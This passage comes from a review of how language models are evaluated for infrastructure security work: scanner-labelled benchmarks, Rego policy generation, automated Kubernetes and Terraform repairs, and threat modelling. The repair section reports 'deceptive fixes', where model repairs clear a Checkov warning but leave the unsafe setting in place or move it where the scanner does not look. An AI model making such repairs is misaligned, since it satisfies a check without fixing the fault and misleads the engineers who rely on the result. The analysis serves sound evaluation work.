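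*IntelliSA* (Mei and Fu, 2026) tested checkers on 241 scripts for the configuration tools Puppet, Ansible and Chef. Seven people had labelled the scripts without using any scanner, and a checker got credit only if it named both the right line and the right type of fault. GLITCH, a rule-based scanner, reached an average F1 of 0.69 over the three tools. The researchers tried two prompts with the language models, one that described each fault in words and one that gave GLITCH's exact rules. Using the rules instead of the descriptions raised GPT-5's score from 0.53 to 0.65 and Grok 4 Fast's from 0.69 to 0.76, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.62 to 0.56.

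The scanner and the models made different mistakes. On the Puppet scripts, GLITCH found 94% of the faults, but only 42% of its warnings were correct. In one false alarm, it flagged a variable named `db_user` with the default value `ironic`, because one of its rules treats a fixed value in a variable with "user" in its name as a possible secret. The value was only the name of a database account. Claude searched the same scripts using GLITCH's rules and found only 62% of the faults, though a slightly higher share of its warnings, 50%, were correct. It did much better when Mei and Fu gave it GLITCH's warnings and asked which were false, with an F1 over 88%.

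They built a hybrid check based on this division of work. GLITCH searches the file, and a small model then removes warnings that look false. They trained the small model on Claude's judgements, and it can run on a company's own machines. Precision rose to 85% for Puppet, 95% for Ansible and 88% for Chef, and the average F1 rose to 0.83. Recall fell for all three because the small model also removed some correct warnings. The largest drop was for Ansible, from 98% to 82%. A filter like this can only remove warnings, so it would not help with the finance department's policy unless somebody first wrote a rule for it.

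These precision figures are also somewhat inflated because Mei and Fu left the 164 scripts without faults, out of 241, out of the scoring. Any false alarms on those scripts went uncounted, although an ordinary pipeline would produce most of its false alarms on clean files.

### When a scanner writes the answer key

Labelling by hand is slow, so several studies have used scanners to label far larger collections. The labels then favour the scanner that produced them, an effect that Gheyi, Uchôa and colleagues (2026) measured in *Decision Models for Definition-Driven GitHub Actions Workflow Smell Detection*. Each of their 1,710 cases was a question about whether a file defining a GitHub pipeline had a particular weakness, such as an outside component without a fixed version. A scanner had proposed nearly all the answers, and people had confirmed them. When the researchers ran the scanner again,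 it matched the dataset's answers in 1,709 cases and failed on the remaining one because it could not read the file. This 99.9% score is very weak evidence of the scanner's accuracy, because the dataset excluded the cases in which people had disagreed with the scanner.

If the correct answers in a test come from a scanner, a model gets a high score by imitating the scanner, including its mistakes. Malul, Meidan and colleagues (2024), in *GenKubeSec*, reported a precision of 0.990 and a recall of 0.999 for a model trained to find faults in Kubernetes files, measured against labels from three rule-based scanners.

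Ghorab and Saied (2026), in *Towards Secure Cloud-Native Computing*, also used three scanners to label Kubernetes files, counting a file as faulty if any scanner flagged it. They trained several models on these labels, including Meta's Llama 3. On 13,723 complete files, Llama 3 had a precision of 99% but found only half the faults, for an F1 of 67%. The researchers then split the files into separate objects. Most objects were clean, so they planted more faults to balance the set. They deleted protective settings, changed safe values or inserted dangerous ones such as `privileged: true`, which gives a program extensive control over the machine it runs on. They kept a planted fault only if at least one scanner flagged it. On this set, Llama 3's F1 was 99.9%.

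BERT, a far smaller model from 2018, also scored above 99% on the balanced set, which suggests that the set had become too easy to show differences between the models. Splitting up the files probably helped, because it left a model less text to search. But the planted faults came from a few kinds of edit that the scanners could recognise, and a model can learn these. Llama 3 still had trouble with the objects that control access, where a fault is often a permission that is slightly too broad, as in the insurance company's dashboard.

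Ghorab and Saied also ran their best model on 2,097 files from a public collection of Kubernetes templates. The model reported 3,209 faults, while the best scanner reported 1,082. The three scanners together reported 1,686 different faults, so at least 1,523 of the model's reports had no counterpart in theirs. Ghorab and Saied present the model's higher count as evidence that it finds complex faults that the scanners miss. They did not check whether the unmatched reports were real faults or false alarms, so the comparison shows only that the model reported more faults.

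For a fairer comparison, Gheyi and colleagues used 46 older pipeline files that people had assessed separately. They ran models that answer a yes-or-no question with a score between 0 and 1 instead of writing text. The question came from a plain-English description of the fault and its exceptions, so nobody had to program a rule. The scanner had an F1 of 87.8%, and Jev 1.13, one of these models, had an F1 of 76.4%. This test may still favour the scanner, because people assessed the files while evaluating it. On the larger set, the best result came from an OpenAI service based on GPT-6 Luna, with an F1 of 88.7%, but Gheyi and colleagues could not fairly compare that with the scanner's near-perfect score.

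They also let GPT-6 Luna answer in text and say when it was uncertain. It did about as well on the cases it decided but left 247 of the 1,710 undecided. An advisory check could pass these cases to a person, but a blocking check would have to stop them or let them through.

Even human labels depend on who makes them. Bin Bari recounts that the makers of SLIC, an early scanner for Puppet, reported a precision of 99% in 2019, measured against their own labels. When other researchers later asked the owners of the code to judge the warnings, the precision fell to 28%. The owners knew which passwords were only placeholders and which servers outsiders couldn't reach. A company's developers would know the same things about their own code, so they may find a check's warnings less useful than its published score suggests.

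### When faults are rare

Test sets usually contain far more faults than ordinary work does. Half of the cases in Gheyi and colleagues' main test were faulty, as were four-fifths of the GitHub scripts in Firouzi and colleagues' sample. Most changes in a well-run pipeline are probably sound. The following illustrative calculation uses invented rates. It assumes a checker that finds 95% of faulty files and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and applies it to 1,000 test files and 1,000 real changes.

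| | Test set, half faulty | Real changes, 2% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 500 | 20 |
| Faulty and flagged | 475 | 19 |
| Clean | 500 | 980 |
| Clean but flagged | 25 | 49 |
| Precision | 475/500 = 95% | 19/68 = 28% |

The checker is equally good in both columns. Its precision falls because there are now 49 clean changes for every faulty one, and 5% of a large number of clean changes is more than 95% of a small number of faulty ones. In general, if *p* is the share of faulty changes, *r* the recall and *f* the share of clean changes that the checker wrongly flags:

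precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

To keep a precision of 95% when only 2% of changes are faulty, the checker could wrongly flag only about one clean change in 1,000, instead of one in 20. In the Turku thesis, Sonnet 4.6 raised a false alarm in about a third of the verdicts that should have been clean. Those verdicts covered whole repositories, and a single change would give the model fewer opportunities for error, but a third is still far above one in 1,000.

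Rare faults can also change which of two checkers looks better. Suppose a more cautious checker finds only 80% of the faults but wrongly flags just 0.5% of clean files. On the half-faulty test set, its F1 is 0.89, compared with 0.95 for the checker in the table. On 1,000 files of which 2% are faulty, it gives 16 correct warnings and about five false ones, for an F1 of 0.78, while the other checker's F1 drops to 0.43. A company with so few faulty files would get the worse tool if it chose the checker with the higher published F1. It can avoid this by looking up each checker's recall and false-alarm rate separately and putting its own estimate of *p* into the formula.

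Adjusting a checker on one set of files may not help on another. Models that return a score need a threshold above which the answer counts as "yes". When Gheyi and colleagues chose thresholds using part of their main set and tested them on other projects from the same set, Jev 1.13's F1 rose from 79.7% to 85.4%. But when they chose a single threshold for each model on the main set and applied it to the 46 older files, the F1 fell. The researchers also added neutral comments, changed the indentation or renamed parts of the files in ways that should not have affected the answer. Two models that had given the same verdicts in three identical runs changed more than 3% of them after these edits. The total F1 hardly changed because the new errors and the new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

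The faults in these tests are also general ones, such as exposed passwords and unencrypted connections, which would be mistakes in almost any company. Security guides and scanner manuals describe these faults, so the models' training data probably covered them, and Firouzi and colleagues warn that it may also have included some of the test files. A company's own rule, such as one that only finance may read the quarterly reports, appears in no public manual. The CISOSE abstract says that scanners struggle with custom organisational policies, but gives no separate result for such policies. Gheyi and colleagues' method of describing a rule in ordinary English would suit a company's own policies, but they tested it only on known types of fault and leave open how well it works on new ones.

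A company can run a similar test on its own changes by checking the last 1,000 without posting any comments and having an experienced engineer judge every warning. With the rates in the table, the engineer would read 68 warnings and get a good estimate of the precision, much as researchers have done with past alarms at Tencent. Recall is harder to estimate, because the checker would pass 932 changes, only one of them faulty. An engineer who read 100 of those at random would have about an 11% chance of finding it. The company could estimate recall with less work by planting violations of its policies in copies of sound changes and counting how many the model finds. These files would still be synthetic, but the policies and the surrounding code would be the company's own.

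## Experiments that run the rules and repairs a model writes

Instead of asking a model about every change, a company can ask it once for a rule in Rego, have an engineer read the rule, and let Open Policy Agent apply it from then on. The rule gives the same result on the same plan every time, whereas a model's verdict can vary between runs. The rule also runs quickly, needs no outside supplier, and stays in the repository where an auditor can read it. But a mistake in the rule recurs on every change until somebody notices it.

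Researchers can also test a model by asking it for code and running what it writes, which requires no answer key. They can check whether a rule compiles, whether the code passes its tests, and whether a scanner still reports a fault after a repair. Passing the tests shows that the code runs and gives the results specified in them, but these checks don't establish that a rule matches what the policy's author meant.

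### From a sentence to a rule

*Prose2Policy (P2P)*, published in March 2026 by Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy of Apple, describes a tool that turns written access policies into Rego. The tool works in stages, so the model never has to get from prose to code in one step.

The model first decides whether a sentence states an access policy, that is, who may or may not do what to which resource. It replaces pronouns with the nouns they stand for and splits combined sentences. For example, a sentence that lets nurses read prescriptions but not change them becomes two policies, one allowing reading and one forbidding changes.

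Next, the model extracts up to six parts from each policy: the decision (allow or deny), the subject, the action, the resource, any condition and any purpose. For example, it should extract an allow decision from "Finance staff may read the quarterly reports for auditing", with finance staff as the subject, reading as the action, the quarterly reports as the resource, auditing as the purpose and no condition. The tool then compares these parts with a schema, a list of the names the organisation's systems use. If the subject, action or resource is missing, the tool stops and shows the administrator what it could not find.

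The model then writes the Rego, which refuses any request that no rule allows. A program called Regal checks the code for style errors and common mistakes, and the tool uses its findings to improve the code. Open Policy Agent compiles the result. Finally, the tool generates and runs tests based on the extracted parts. A positive test is a request that the policy should allow, and a negative test is one that it should refuse.

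Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy ran the tool on 485 statements from ACRE, a research collection of written access rules. It accepted 389 and rejected 96 as too ambiguous, although an earlier tool had identified all 485 as access-control statements. Of the 389 resulting policies, 371 compiled (reported as 95.3%). Of those 371, 305 passed their positive tests (82.2%) and 367 passed their negative tests (98.9%). At most 63% of the original 485 statements therefore produced a rule that compiled and passed its positive tests. The paper does not name the model used.

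The 98.9% pass rate on negative tests is weaker evidence than it looks, because these rules refuse everyone by default, and a rule that refused everyone would pass every negative test. The positive tests are more informative, but their results depend heavily on how the tool generates them. When fixed rules generated the tests instead of a model, the positive pass rate was only 62.1%. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the failures to the test generator, which handles nested conditions and times of day poorly, rather than to the Rego. They may be right, but they report no separate review of the failed rules to confirm it.

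### In stages or in one prompt

*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, September 2026) tested whether the staged pipeline produces correct policies more often than a single prompt. The experiment used the 372 ACRE statements for which the dataset lists a subject, an action and a resource. One arm sent each statement through an extended version of the pipeline. The other gave the model one prompt containing the statement and a request for valid Rego that denies access by default. Both arms used Claude (the paper gives no version) at temperature 0 to minimize variation in the output. A policy counted as correct only if it compiled, passed the style check, and passed both positive and negative tests.

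| Share of all 372 statements | Single prompt | Staged pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 20.7% | 55.4% |
| Compiled | 20.7% | 54.0% |
| Passed the style check | 17.5% | 53.8% |
| Passed the positive tests | 17.7% | 51.3% |
| Passed the negative tests | 19.9% | 53.2% |
| Passed all four | 15.3% | 50.3% |

The pipeline did more than three times as well overall, mostly because the single prompt produced no code for 295 of the 372 statements. On the 77 statements that both attempted, the pipeline got 70 right (90.9%) and the single prompt got 57 right (74.0%). This smaller difference is the better measure of how well each writes rules. A developer who receives no code will notice at once and ask again, but a wrong rule may go into use.

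The pipeline also rejected 166 statements for lacking a clear subject, action or resource, even though the researchers had chosen the 372 statements because the dataset lists all three. People would still have to translate or reword the rejected statements.

The paper separately examines mistakes that give access to the wrong people. One is to translate a prohibition into code that merely fails to grant permission. Suppose the insurance company's policy forbids contractors to read the quarterly reports. If the code has no rule about contractors and refuses access by default, another rule that allows all finance staff will let in any contractors among them. The single prompt produced an explicit prohibition for three of eight such policies, and the pipeline did so for seven. Of five policies about people's own records, the single prompt kept the ownership condition in two and the pipeline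 in all five. Of nine policies that depend on a status such as "pending", the single prompt kept the status condition in five and the pipeline in all nine.

These samples are tiny, and a fixed check in the pipeline explains the perfect scores. The check searches the original sentence for phrases such as "their own" or "pending" and sends an error back to the model if the Rego has no matching condition. The evaluation then counts policies that contain this same condition. So the result shows that the check works on the wordings it recognises, but it could miss a policy that expresses the same limit in other words.

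### A misreading that passes its tests

Among the failures that Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy list is a policy about "the assigned nurse" that becomes a rule for all nurses. The insurance company could meet the same problem with this sentence: "The auditor assigned to a quarterly report may read it." Suppose the model extracts the auditor, the reading and the report, but overlooks "assigned". The rule and two tests might then look like this:

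```rego
package reports

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.subject.role == "auditor"
  input.action == "read"
  input.resource.type == "quarterly_report"
}

test_auditor_may_read if {
  allow with input as {
    "subject": {"id": "maria", "role": "auditor"},
    "action": "read",
    "resource": {"type": "quarterly_report"}
  }
}

test_sales_may_not_read if {
  not allow with input as {
    "subject": {"id": "tom", "role": "sales"},
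    "action": "read",
    "resource": {"type": "quarterly_report"}
  }
}
```

The rule compiles. Maria, an auditor, can read the report and Tom from sales can't, so both tests pass. But every auditor in the company can now read every quarterly report. The rule needs one more line, `input.resource.auditor == input.subject.id`, and the tests do not reveal this because they came from the same faulty extraction. This test would have exposed the error:

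```rego
test_other_auditor_may_not_read if {
  not allow with input as {
    "subject": {"id": "maria", "role": "auditor"},
    "action": "read",
    "resource": {"type": "quarterly_report", "auditor": "jonas"}
  }
}
```

In this test, Maria asks for a report assigned to Jonas. The faulty rule gives her access, so the test fails. Only someone who had noticed the word "assigned" would think to write this test.

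Suppose instead that the model had written the correct rule but the same two tests. Maria's positive test would fail because its request doesn't include the report's auditor. Some of Prose2Policy's failed positive tests could well be like this, with a correct rule and a poor test. The September version of the pipeline repairs such tests. A program reads the conditions in the generated rule and adds any missing fields to the positive test, so it would list Maria as the report's auditor and the correct rule would pass. The faulty rule would pass too, with nothing added, so the positive test could no longer be used to distinguish between the two rules.

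The same pipeline adjusts negative tests, which are requests that the rule should refuse. If such a request meets all the rule's conditions, the program changes one field so that the rule refuses it. This is sensible when the model has written a careless test. But the program cannot distinguish a careless test from a request that the rule wrongly allows, so the adjustment could remove the one test that had caught a real fault.

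The 50.3% is therefore the share of policies whose code works and agrees with tests partly fitted to that code. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that this measure does not show full agreement with the policy's intent. In both papers, they plan to separate the writing of tests from the writing of rules, using a second model or people, "to reduce the risk of correlated errors". A second model could still misread the policy in the same way. For an important policy, it is more reliable to have someone who knows the policy write a few tests before seeing the rule, especially requests that should only just fail, like Maria's for Jonas's report. The company has to do this only once per rule.

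### Repairs that satisfy the scanner

Repairs raise a similar problem, with a scanner in place of the tests. In *LLMSecConfig*, Ye, Le and Babar (February 2025) reported that their system repaired 94.3% of 1,000 Kubernetes configurations, against 40.2% for the GPT-4o-mini baseline. The scanner, Checkov, first finds the faults. The model then receives Checkov's report, the documentation for each rule and the rule's source code, and writes a repair. Checkov scans the new file, and the process repeats until no faults remain or the system runs out of attempts. The model therefore has the code of the check it must pass, and a repair counts as successful when Checkov finds no faults.

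An example in the paper suggests how such a repair could go wrong. One Checkov rule requires the setting `allowPrivilegeEscalation` to be `false`, which stops a program from gaining more rights than the program that started it. Ye and colleagues point out that Kubernetes ignores this setting if the container (the packaged application) also has a powerful permission called `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. A model could change the setting and satisfy the rule but leave the container as dangerous as before. A full scan might still catch the permission through another rule, but the disappearance of the original warning would not show that the container was safer.

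*TerraProbe*, a study published in June 2026, set out to measure how often this happens. Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026), in *TerraProbe*, gave three models a Terraform file and one Checkov warning, and asked for a minimal repair that left unrelated resources alone. Each model had one attempt at each warning. The models were older ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each of them, the researchers assessed 96 repairs, 28 to files with a planted fault and 68 to real files from public projects. They applied five checks:

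| Check | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original warning is gone | 83.3% | 89.6% | 87.5% |
| Checkov reports no faults at all | 10.4% | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| Terraform accepts the file's structure | 90.6% | 93.8% | 95.8% |
| Terraform can produce a plan | 39.6% | 43.8% | 48.0% |
| The plan can be compared with the one before the repair | 38.5% | 42.7% | 47.0% |

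The researchers ran the checks side by side, so a repair could fail one and pass the next, and the percentages need not fall from one check to the next. Some of the failures also have little to do with the repairs. The prompt told the models to fix one fault and leave the others alone, so a file with five faults still has four after a perfect repair, and a low score on the full scan is expected. Many of the real files could not produce a plan even before the repair, because the test environment could not load the outside components they needed. When the researchers added supporting files, the number of Gemini's repairs to real files that reached the plan comparison rose from 14 to 45.

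Human reviewers then examined the repairs that had reached the comparison. A repair counted as a "deceptive fix" if it removed the warning and produced a valid plan but left the unsafe condition in place. The term does not imply that the model intended to deceive, and the researchers found no evidence that it did. None of the three models produced a deceptive fix on the planted faults. On the real files, the reviewers found that 10 of Gemini's 14 repairs were deceptive fixes, as were nine of GPT-4o's 14 and eight of Claude's 14.

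The paper's most striking figure, that 10 of Gemini's 14 comparable repairs (71.4%) were deceptive fixes, is fragile. Nine of the 10 concerned a single Checkov rule. Adding the supporting files made another 31 repairs comparable, and none of those repairs was deceptive, so the share for all 45 real files is 22%.

What happened in those nine cases is also somewhat uncertain. Alsaid and colleagues describe the rule, CKV2_AWS_11, as a check for permissions that cover every resource in an AWS account, and say that the model moved the wildcard granting such access to a place that Checkov did not scan. But *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz, 2026) identifies the same rule as a check on whether a private network keeps traffic logs. Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code* describes such a check under the matching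 number, APPSEC2_AWS_11. If the rule concerns logs, moving a wildcard could not have cleared the warning, and someone would have to re-examine the files to find out what did.

The paper also says that the deceptive fixes passed all five checks, but nine of Gemini's 10 introduced a new Checkov finding, so those nine cannot have passed the full scan. A company could catch fixes like these by comparing the complete scans from before and after a repair and holding any change that adds a finding. This would also hold up some good repairs, since 10 of Gemini's 23 sound repairs to the planted faults added a finding. For changes to permissions, Alsaid and colleagues recommend a policy simulator, which tests the access itself instead of the text of the file by working out who could do what before and after the repair.

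### The choice of scanner

Even a full scan gives an answer that depends on the scanner. In August 2026, Vargas and colleagues published a test in which seven models wrote new Terraform files for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. The prompts came in three levels of detail. The simplest left security out, the middle one gave general advice, and the most detailed named the Checkov and Trivy rules along with the settings they require. Both scanners then checked every file that Terraform accepted as valid. These are the results for the three commercial models with the most detailed prompt:

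| Model | Valid files | Passed Checkov | Passed Trivy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 134 | 31 (23.1%) | 124 (92.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 106 | 2 (1.9%) | 84 (79.2%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 146 | 2 (1.4%) | 24 (16.4%) |

The study's label is Claude Opus 4, but its requests went to `claude-opus-4-5`, so the figures probably belong to the later Opus 4.5.

Nearly all of the 134 files passed Trivy, but most failed Checkov. Much of the difference comes from what counted as a pass. A file failed Checkov if it broke any rule, however minor, but failed Trivy only if it had a finding of medium severity or worse. The most common Checkov failures were storage buckets that lacked event notifications or a copy in another region. A company might want both, but lacking them does not make a bucket public. Every file from these three models that passed Checkov also passed Trivy, while 93 of Claude's files passed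 only Trivy and would have been stopped by a pipeline that blocked every change with a Checkov finding.

The prompt also affected the results. When it didn't mention security, only four of Claude's files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov. GPT-5.4 did worse with the most detailed prompt than with general advice, passing Trivy 24 times instead of 51. The researchers attribute this to encrypted logs and other additions that the detailed prompt encouraged, which created links between resources that Trivy could not resolve. WizardCoder-33B, an older open model, wrote valid Terraform in 78% of its attempts, but with the detailed prompt only one of its files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov.

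Vargas and colleagues also returned the scanners' findings to the models and asked for a corrected file. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4% across all prompts, but on Checkov it reached only 2.8%. WizardCoder's rate on Trivy rose from 0.5% to 42.1%, but this gain is smaller than it looks because its valid files fell from 397 to 171. The pass rates cover only valid files, so they exclude repairs that broke the Terraform.

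*Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026), which used 100 tasks, also found that scanners differ. Across 1,196 generated files, Checkov reported 14,017 findings, KICS 14,033 and Trivy 10,753. Checkov and KICS did not necessarily find the same faults, despite their similar totals. A single severity threshold would also be hard to apply to all three, because Checkov gives severities only with a commercial subscription.

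Comparing files from different authors with the same tools reduces the influence of the scanner. Shaw ran the three scanners on 634 templates written by people and on generated files of similar size. The files from the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many findings per resource as the human templates. Just over half of the 100 tasks called for something insecure, such as an open port for remote logins, so a finding there shows only that the model followed instructions. When those tasks were excluded, every model's files still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human templates. But the human templates came from three public collections of production-style and reference set-ups, and may be tidier than what a busy team writes for itself.

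## Threat prediction judged by experts and by trial attacks

A faulty Terraform file already contains its fault, so researchers can label it and count a checker's errors. Threat prediction concerns what an attacker might do later, and nobody has the answer key when the model gives its answer. The term also covers three different tasks, which need different tests. For the insurance company's dashboard, which would let sales staff read the quarterly reports, they might look like this:

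| Task | Example of a prediction | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing threats from a design | Someone in sales could leak unpublished figures. | Compare the list with one that experts wrote for the same design. |
| Anticipating an attacker's steps | An intruder steals a salesperson's password, takes on the dashboard's role and copies the reports. | Try the steps in a test system, or compare them with a real intrusion. |
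| Forecasting exploitation | There is a 4% chance that attackers will exploit a known flaw in the dashboard's charting library within 30 days. | Record the forecast, wait 30 days and see what happened. |

Only a comparison with later events directly measures how well a model predicts threats. Agreement with experts shows that the model identifies the same threats they do. A successful trial attack shows that a route is open, but a real attacker might choose another one.

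### Listing threats from a design

*ACSE-Eval* (Munshi, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) tested threat lists on 100 designs for AWS systems, from simple websites to systems spread over several regions. Engineers created the designs with help from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and included deliberate faults in some, such as an open storage bucket. Pairs of security engineers identified the threats to each design. The team also turned the designs into code and ran it in a test environment.

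Six models received the code and had to classify the threats by STRIDE, ATT&CK and the OWASP Top 10, a list of ten serious kinds of weakness in web applications. The table gives each model's recall, measured against the engineers' entries. In these runs, the prompt included three worked examples and a description of how the components connect.

| Model | STRIDE | OWASP Top 10 | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|---|
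| GPT-4.1 | 98.7% | 90.0% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95.7% | 74.8% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9% | 85.1% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 88.8% | 71.8% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o | 84.2% | 62.4% | 27.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19.6% | 15.4% | 8.2% |

High STRIDE scores are easy to get because STRIDE has only six categories and recall does not penalise extra entries. A program that named all six every time would score 100%. ATT&CK has hundreds of techniques, and GPT-4.1 missed half of those the engineers had listed. ATT&CK techniques are also more useful because a specific technique gives the security team something to watch for, whereas "information disclosure" applies to almost any system that holds data.

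The worked examples helped some models and harmed others, raising GPT-4o's STRIDE recall from 66% to 84% but lowering Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 58% to 20%. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones may well do better on ATT&CK.

Building this dataset took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. In *ThreatModeling-LLM*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) had used a method for banking systems that needed less expert time. They drew diagrams of how data moves through 50 banking applications, such as cash machines, and used Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool to list the threats. GPT models proposed countermeasures and matched them to codes in NIST's catalogue of security controls, and experts checked the results. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 40 of the applications and tested it on the other ten.

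With this training and a better prompt, the model's accuracy in naming the control codes rose from 0.36 to 0.69, its precision from 0.49 to 0.73, and its recall from 0.36 to 0.73. But the threats in the answer key came from Microsoft's tool, so these scores have the same weakness as those measured against scanners' labels. The researchers also measured how closely the model's wording resembled the key. That score rose only from 0.944 to 0.979, so it is little use for telling a good threat list from a poor one.

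Large companies have begun to publish their own approaches. Shostack + Friends' *Secure By Design roundup* (2025) reported that JPMorganChase had announced a paper on its threat modelling. In *Automated Threat Modeling using Artificial Intelligence on User Stories within the SDLC*, Hossain (2026) of SAP America proposed starting even earlier, from the user story, a short description of a feature from the user's point of view. The test story was about logging in with a Google account to Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure web application that OWASP built for training.

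GPT-5 derived 14 security tasks from this story and Gemini Pro derived 10. Hossain counts six that overlap, but this number is uncertain because several tasks appear in both the overlapping and unique lists. Neither model covered outdated components or two kinds of unsafe data handling, although Juice Shop is known for all three. The input may partly explain these omissions, since a sentence about logging in hardly suggests an outdated component. Hossain had no independent list from an expert, so nobody can calculate precision or recall for either model.

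The undated blog post *threat modeling with llms* reports recall and precision for a single sample application on AWS. It describes a system in which one model interviews the developer and another determines when there is enough detail. The system then drafts a description of likely attackers, entry points and assets, which a person verifies, and looks for chains of threats across several components. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, it reached a recall of 0.86 and a precision of 0.46. STRIDE GPT, an existing tool with no such interview, reached a recall of 0.43 and a precision of 0.14.

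The interview may account for much of this gain, because design documents leave out a lot that developers know. The system in *Auspex* (2025) addresses the same problem by first turning the documents into a description of the components and their relations, and then listing threats. Two papers from the training institute SANS cover related questions, though neither abstract gives any scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Automated Threat Modeling* (Sekercan, 2025) compares models as assistants for threat modelling. *Secure By Design* (Oswald, 2026) examines how well models work from design documents, particularly when they also receive information about the infrastructure.

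Low precision is also harder to interpret for threats than for configuration faults. An engineer can check a reported fault by opening the file and confirming, for example, that a bucket is private. If a model lists a threat that the experts did not, the threat may be irrelevant or the experts may have overlooked it. Even if no such attack has happened yet, either explanation is possible.

Threat lists also vary from run to run. *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, by the threat modelling training firm Shostack + Friends, describes a student who gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats on one run and 44 on another. Some participants received more than 50 pages, which nobody wanted to review. A longer list will usually have better recall, but the extra threats are of little use if the reviewer stops reading before reaching them.

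### Putting known threats into categories

In two studies, researchers in Canada tested whether models could classify threats they were given, a narrower skill than discovering them. The researchers took six threats to 5G mobile networks from published work and asked models which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each. This required 36 yes-or-no decisions, 14 of which are "yes" in the answer key.

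*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2025) tested five commercial models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best accuracy was 72%, according to Carleton University, where the two researchers are based. A program that always answered "no" would get 61% (22 of the 36 decisions) right.

Some of the errors are debatable. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that handles users' connections. All the models classified this as spoofing, as most people probably would, but the answer key lists only information disclosure because AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy classified the threat from the user's point of view. They acknowledge that other classifications may be possible.

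Another error, leaving out the attacker's next step, matters more for prediction. For an attacker eavesdropping on traffic, nearly all the models' answers listed only information disclosure. The answer key also lists spoofing and tampering, because the attacker could replay the recorded traffic.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, May 2026) repeated the test with eight small open models from the Llama family, with one to eight billion parameters. Three had extra training on telecommunications texts and one on security texts. The researchers varied the prompt, its formatting and the randomness of the answers, which gave 52 configurations. They multiplied each F1 score by the share of usable answers, because some replies contained invented categories or contradicted themselves.

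The best configuration, Llama 3.1 8B with examples in the prompt, scored 69%. Models with eight billion parameters generally did best, but with randomness switched off, the three-billion group averaged less than the one-billion group (36% against 39%). Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that the gains from size are "neither consistent nor sufficient for reliable threat modelling". Extra training on telecommunications or security did not consistently help either.

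A program that answered "yes" to all 36 questions would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 39% and an F1 of 56%. Only eight of the 52 configurations had a higher F1. No model ever replied that it could not decide.

However, the test is so small that one more correct "yes" would have raised the best score from 69% to 73%. The models are also far weaker than the leading commercial ones, so the results mainly apply to companies that would run a small model on their own hardware.

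### From a threat list to an experiment

A team can try a predicted attack instead of asking experts whether it is plausible. Security chaos engineering means causing controlled faults or attacks in a system to find out whether its defences respond. The team describes the system's normal state and writes a hypothesis, such as "the monitoring service will raise an alert if someone misuses this permission". It then misuses the permission in a controlled environment and watches for the alert.

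Bedoya, Palacios and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing DevSecOps practice with Large Language Models and Security Chaos Engineering*, combined security chaos engineering with a language model. The team uses the model to help find threats while designing the system, and runs chaos experiments to look for flaws that the usual security tools may miss. Their case is a retail company that needs to produce secure software quickly.

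In the master's thesis *Resilient DevSecOps* (Universidad del Rosario, Bogotá), Betancourt Alonso (2026) repeated two of the experiments. In one, misusing the permissions of AWS CodeBuild, which builds software in a pipeline, triggered alerts from GuardDuty, AWS's monitoring service. In the other, an AWS code analyser flagged a database query that accepted unchecked input. According to the thesis, people built the experiments by hand, using the model's output as a starting point. Both experiments concerned mistakes that AWS's tools already recognised, so the results are better evidence that the defences worked than that the model had predicted a new threat.

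A successor study had the model plan the attack in more detail. Marín-Caballero, Betancourt Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipating Adversary Behavior in DevSecOps Scenarios through Large Language Models*, used models to draw attack-defence trees, which are diagrams of the steps towards an attacker's goal and the countermeasures at each step. Their example was an imagined defence ministry that tracks ammunition, medical kits and rations with a system on AWS. The system uses rented servers, CodeBuild and a code analyser. A security analyst works with the model in six phases:

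1. Application security context: the analyst asks general questions, such as what threat modelling is, to keep the model on the subject.
2. Prompt context: the analyst describes the system's situation, its components with their safeguards, the attacker's goal and the root of the tree. The researchers found that adding further items to these four led the models to write meaningless code.
3. Insert prompt: the analyst gives the model this summary of the system, and the model drafts the tree as text that a program can turn into a diagram.
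4. Attack context: the model develops the branches, often one component at a time, and the analyst checks that each leads to the goal. For a detailed branch, the analyst supplies a written attack procedure, for example from HackTricks, a public collection of attack methods.
5. Cosmetic context: the model adjusts fonts and colours and removes redundant connections.
6. Expert validation: the analyst looks for irrelevant attacks, invented safeguards and disconnected steps, and returns the tree to the model for correction if necessary.

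The result is joint work by an analyst and a model, and the study did not measure how much each contributed.

### Scoring the trees

Marín-Caballero and colleagues rated each tree with three measures. In these formulas, *n* is the number of attack steps in the tree.

MITRE score = 100 × (steps with a suitable ATT&CK technique) / *n*

Ordered score = 100 × (1 − (steps out of order + dead ends) / *n*)

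Usable score = 100 × (commands, inputs and expected results present) / 3*n*

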